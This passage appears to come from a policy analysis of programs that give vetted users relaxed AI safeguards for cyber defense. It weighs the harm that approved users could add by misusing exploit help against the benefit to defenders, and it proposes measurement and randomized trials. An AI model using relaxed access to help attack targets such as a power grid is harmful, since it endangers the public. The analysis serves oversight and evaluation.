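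A small advantage at each step can become a large one over a whole attack. If an attack has five steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 33% of the time. Attackers can retry failed steps, which narrows the gap, but each attempt gives the victim another chance to notice the attack.

This matters most for well-defended targets such as a power grid. Most of the attacks the British agency has seen used familiar weaknesses, for which a free model is probably good enough. The attackers who would gain most from a restricted model are those who need a new exploit. Some work for governments that already employ experts who can write one, though a model could let them attack more targets at once.

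A lead of four to seven months also gives defenders time to fix the flaws the stronger model finds. Defenders had made little use of that time by November, when only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported had been patched.

### An illustration of added harm

The harm that a trusted-access scheme adds is the difference between the harm approved users do with it and the harm they would have done without it. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 approved users misuse their access and each causes $1 million of damage with the relaxed model, or $20 million in total. With the best alternative, perhaps an open-weight model, each would have caused $900,000 of damage, or $18 million in total. The scheme therefore adds $2 million of damage.

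This assumes that all 20 would have used the alternative. A dishonest employee might attack a former boss with a tool already on the work computer but never bother to set up another model at home. If five of the 20 are like that, they add the full 100 units each and the other 15 add 10 each, so the scheme adds 650 units.

The defenders' benefit needs the same adjustment, since they can download open-weight models too. Suppose the scheme has 1,000 honest users, and each prevents 10 units of harm with the relaxed model and 9 with the best alternative. The scheme then adds 1,000 units of benefit, not 10,000. The result depends on who has a good alternative:

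| Who has a close alternative | Added harm | Added benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Nobody | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Defenders only | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Attackers only | 200 | 10,000 | 9,800 |

If defenders and attackers both have a close alternative to the scheme, it matters less, but this doesn't change whether it is worthwhile. The scheme does more harm than good only when attackers depend on it and defenders could manage well without it.

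Some of the most permissive models, those with open weights, may help defenders more than attackers. If they are about as good as closed models at finding flaws but worse at writing exploits, a defender who only wants to repair code loses little by using one, while an attacker who needs an exploit for a hard target loses more. This is a reason to give relaxed access for finding and repairing flaws quite widely, and to give help with exploits only to people who need it for their work. These include penetration testers and, sometimes, maintainers who need a working exploit to decide which of many suspected flaws to fix first.

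Some defenders, however, have worse alternatives than attackers. A small charity may have nobody who can run a Chinese model, and a bank or government agency may forbid its staff to use one, whereas criminals don't have to follow such rules. The "Attackers only" row is closer to the truth for these defenders, and refusing them access would do significant harm.

The averages in this example can also obscure a single disastrous attack. If 19 abusers each add 10 units of harm and the twentieth uses the relaxed model to shut down a power grid, adding 5,000 units, the total harm far exceeds the 1,000 units of benefit. Developers would need to estimate the chance of such an attack separately, because none may have occurred in the period they measured.

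### What the figures can be compared with

Most of the developers' figures on benefits have no comparison group, meaning similar organizations that didn't get access.

| Figure | Comparison available |
|---|---|
| 129,000 verified flaws at Glasswing partners | None |
| Bug-finding more than ten times faster at several partners | The same partners' earlier rate |
| 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | An earlier version of Firefox and an older model |
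| 94% of reviewed open-source findings confirmed | None |
| 34 of 50 CyScenarioBench tasks completed with Red Team Access | The same model with other safeguards |

Comparisons with the past are weak evidence because the partners were probably also hiring more people, buying other AI tools and worrying more about attacks during the same months. Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. This is useful because customers can install those patches, but it doesn't show how many the company would have produced with a public model. Only the CyScenarioBench test isolates the effect of the safeguards, and it measures performance on set tasks, not whether anyone became safer.

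Outside review has also been partial. Security firms working with Anthropic checked whether a sample of its findings were real, and VulnCheck and Cornelißen checked its published counts. None examined whether Anthropic approves the right people or catches those who misuse their access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an independent audit of its vetting or misuse detection, or the number of approved accounts it has closed for misuse.

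If a developer closed 50 of 10,000 approved accounts, the 0.5% revocation rate could include accounts closed because of unpaid bills, lost security keys or honest mistakes about the scope of a test. The developer should report misuse separately, along with how it found each case and how long the user had access. A sudden rise in reported misuse could mean more misuse or better detection.

Developers could learn more about the benefits by running a trial. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access, so it could randomly choose which approved organizations get access first and compare them with those still waiting. This trial would be fairly cheap. It should exempt any organization under attack.

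Breaches are probably too rare to be a trial's main measure of whether access helps defenders. If 5% of organizations would normally suffer a serious breach in a year and access halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Glasswing had about 200 organizations in total after its June expansion. A trial could detect a difference within months by measuring how many confirmed flaws each organization repairs and how long each repair takes.
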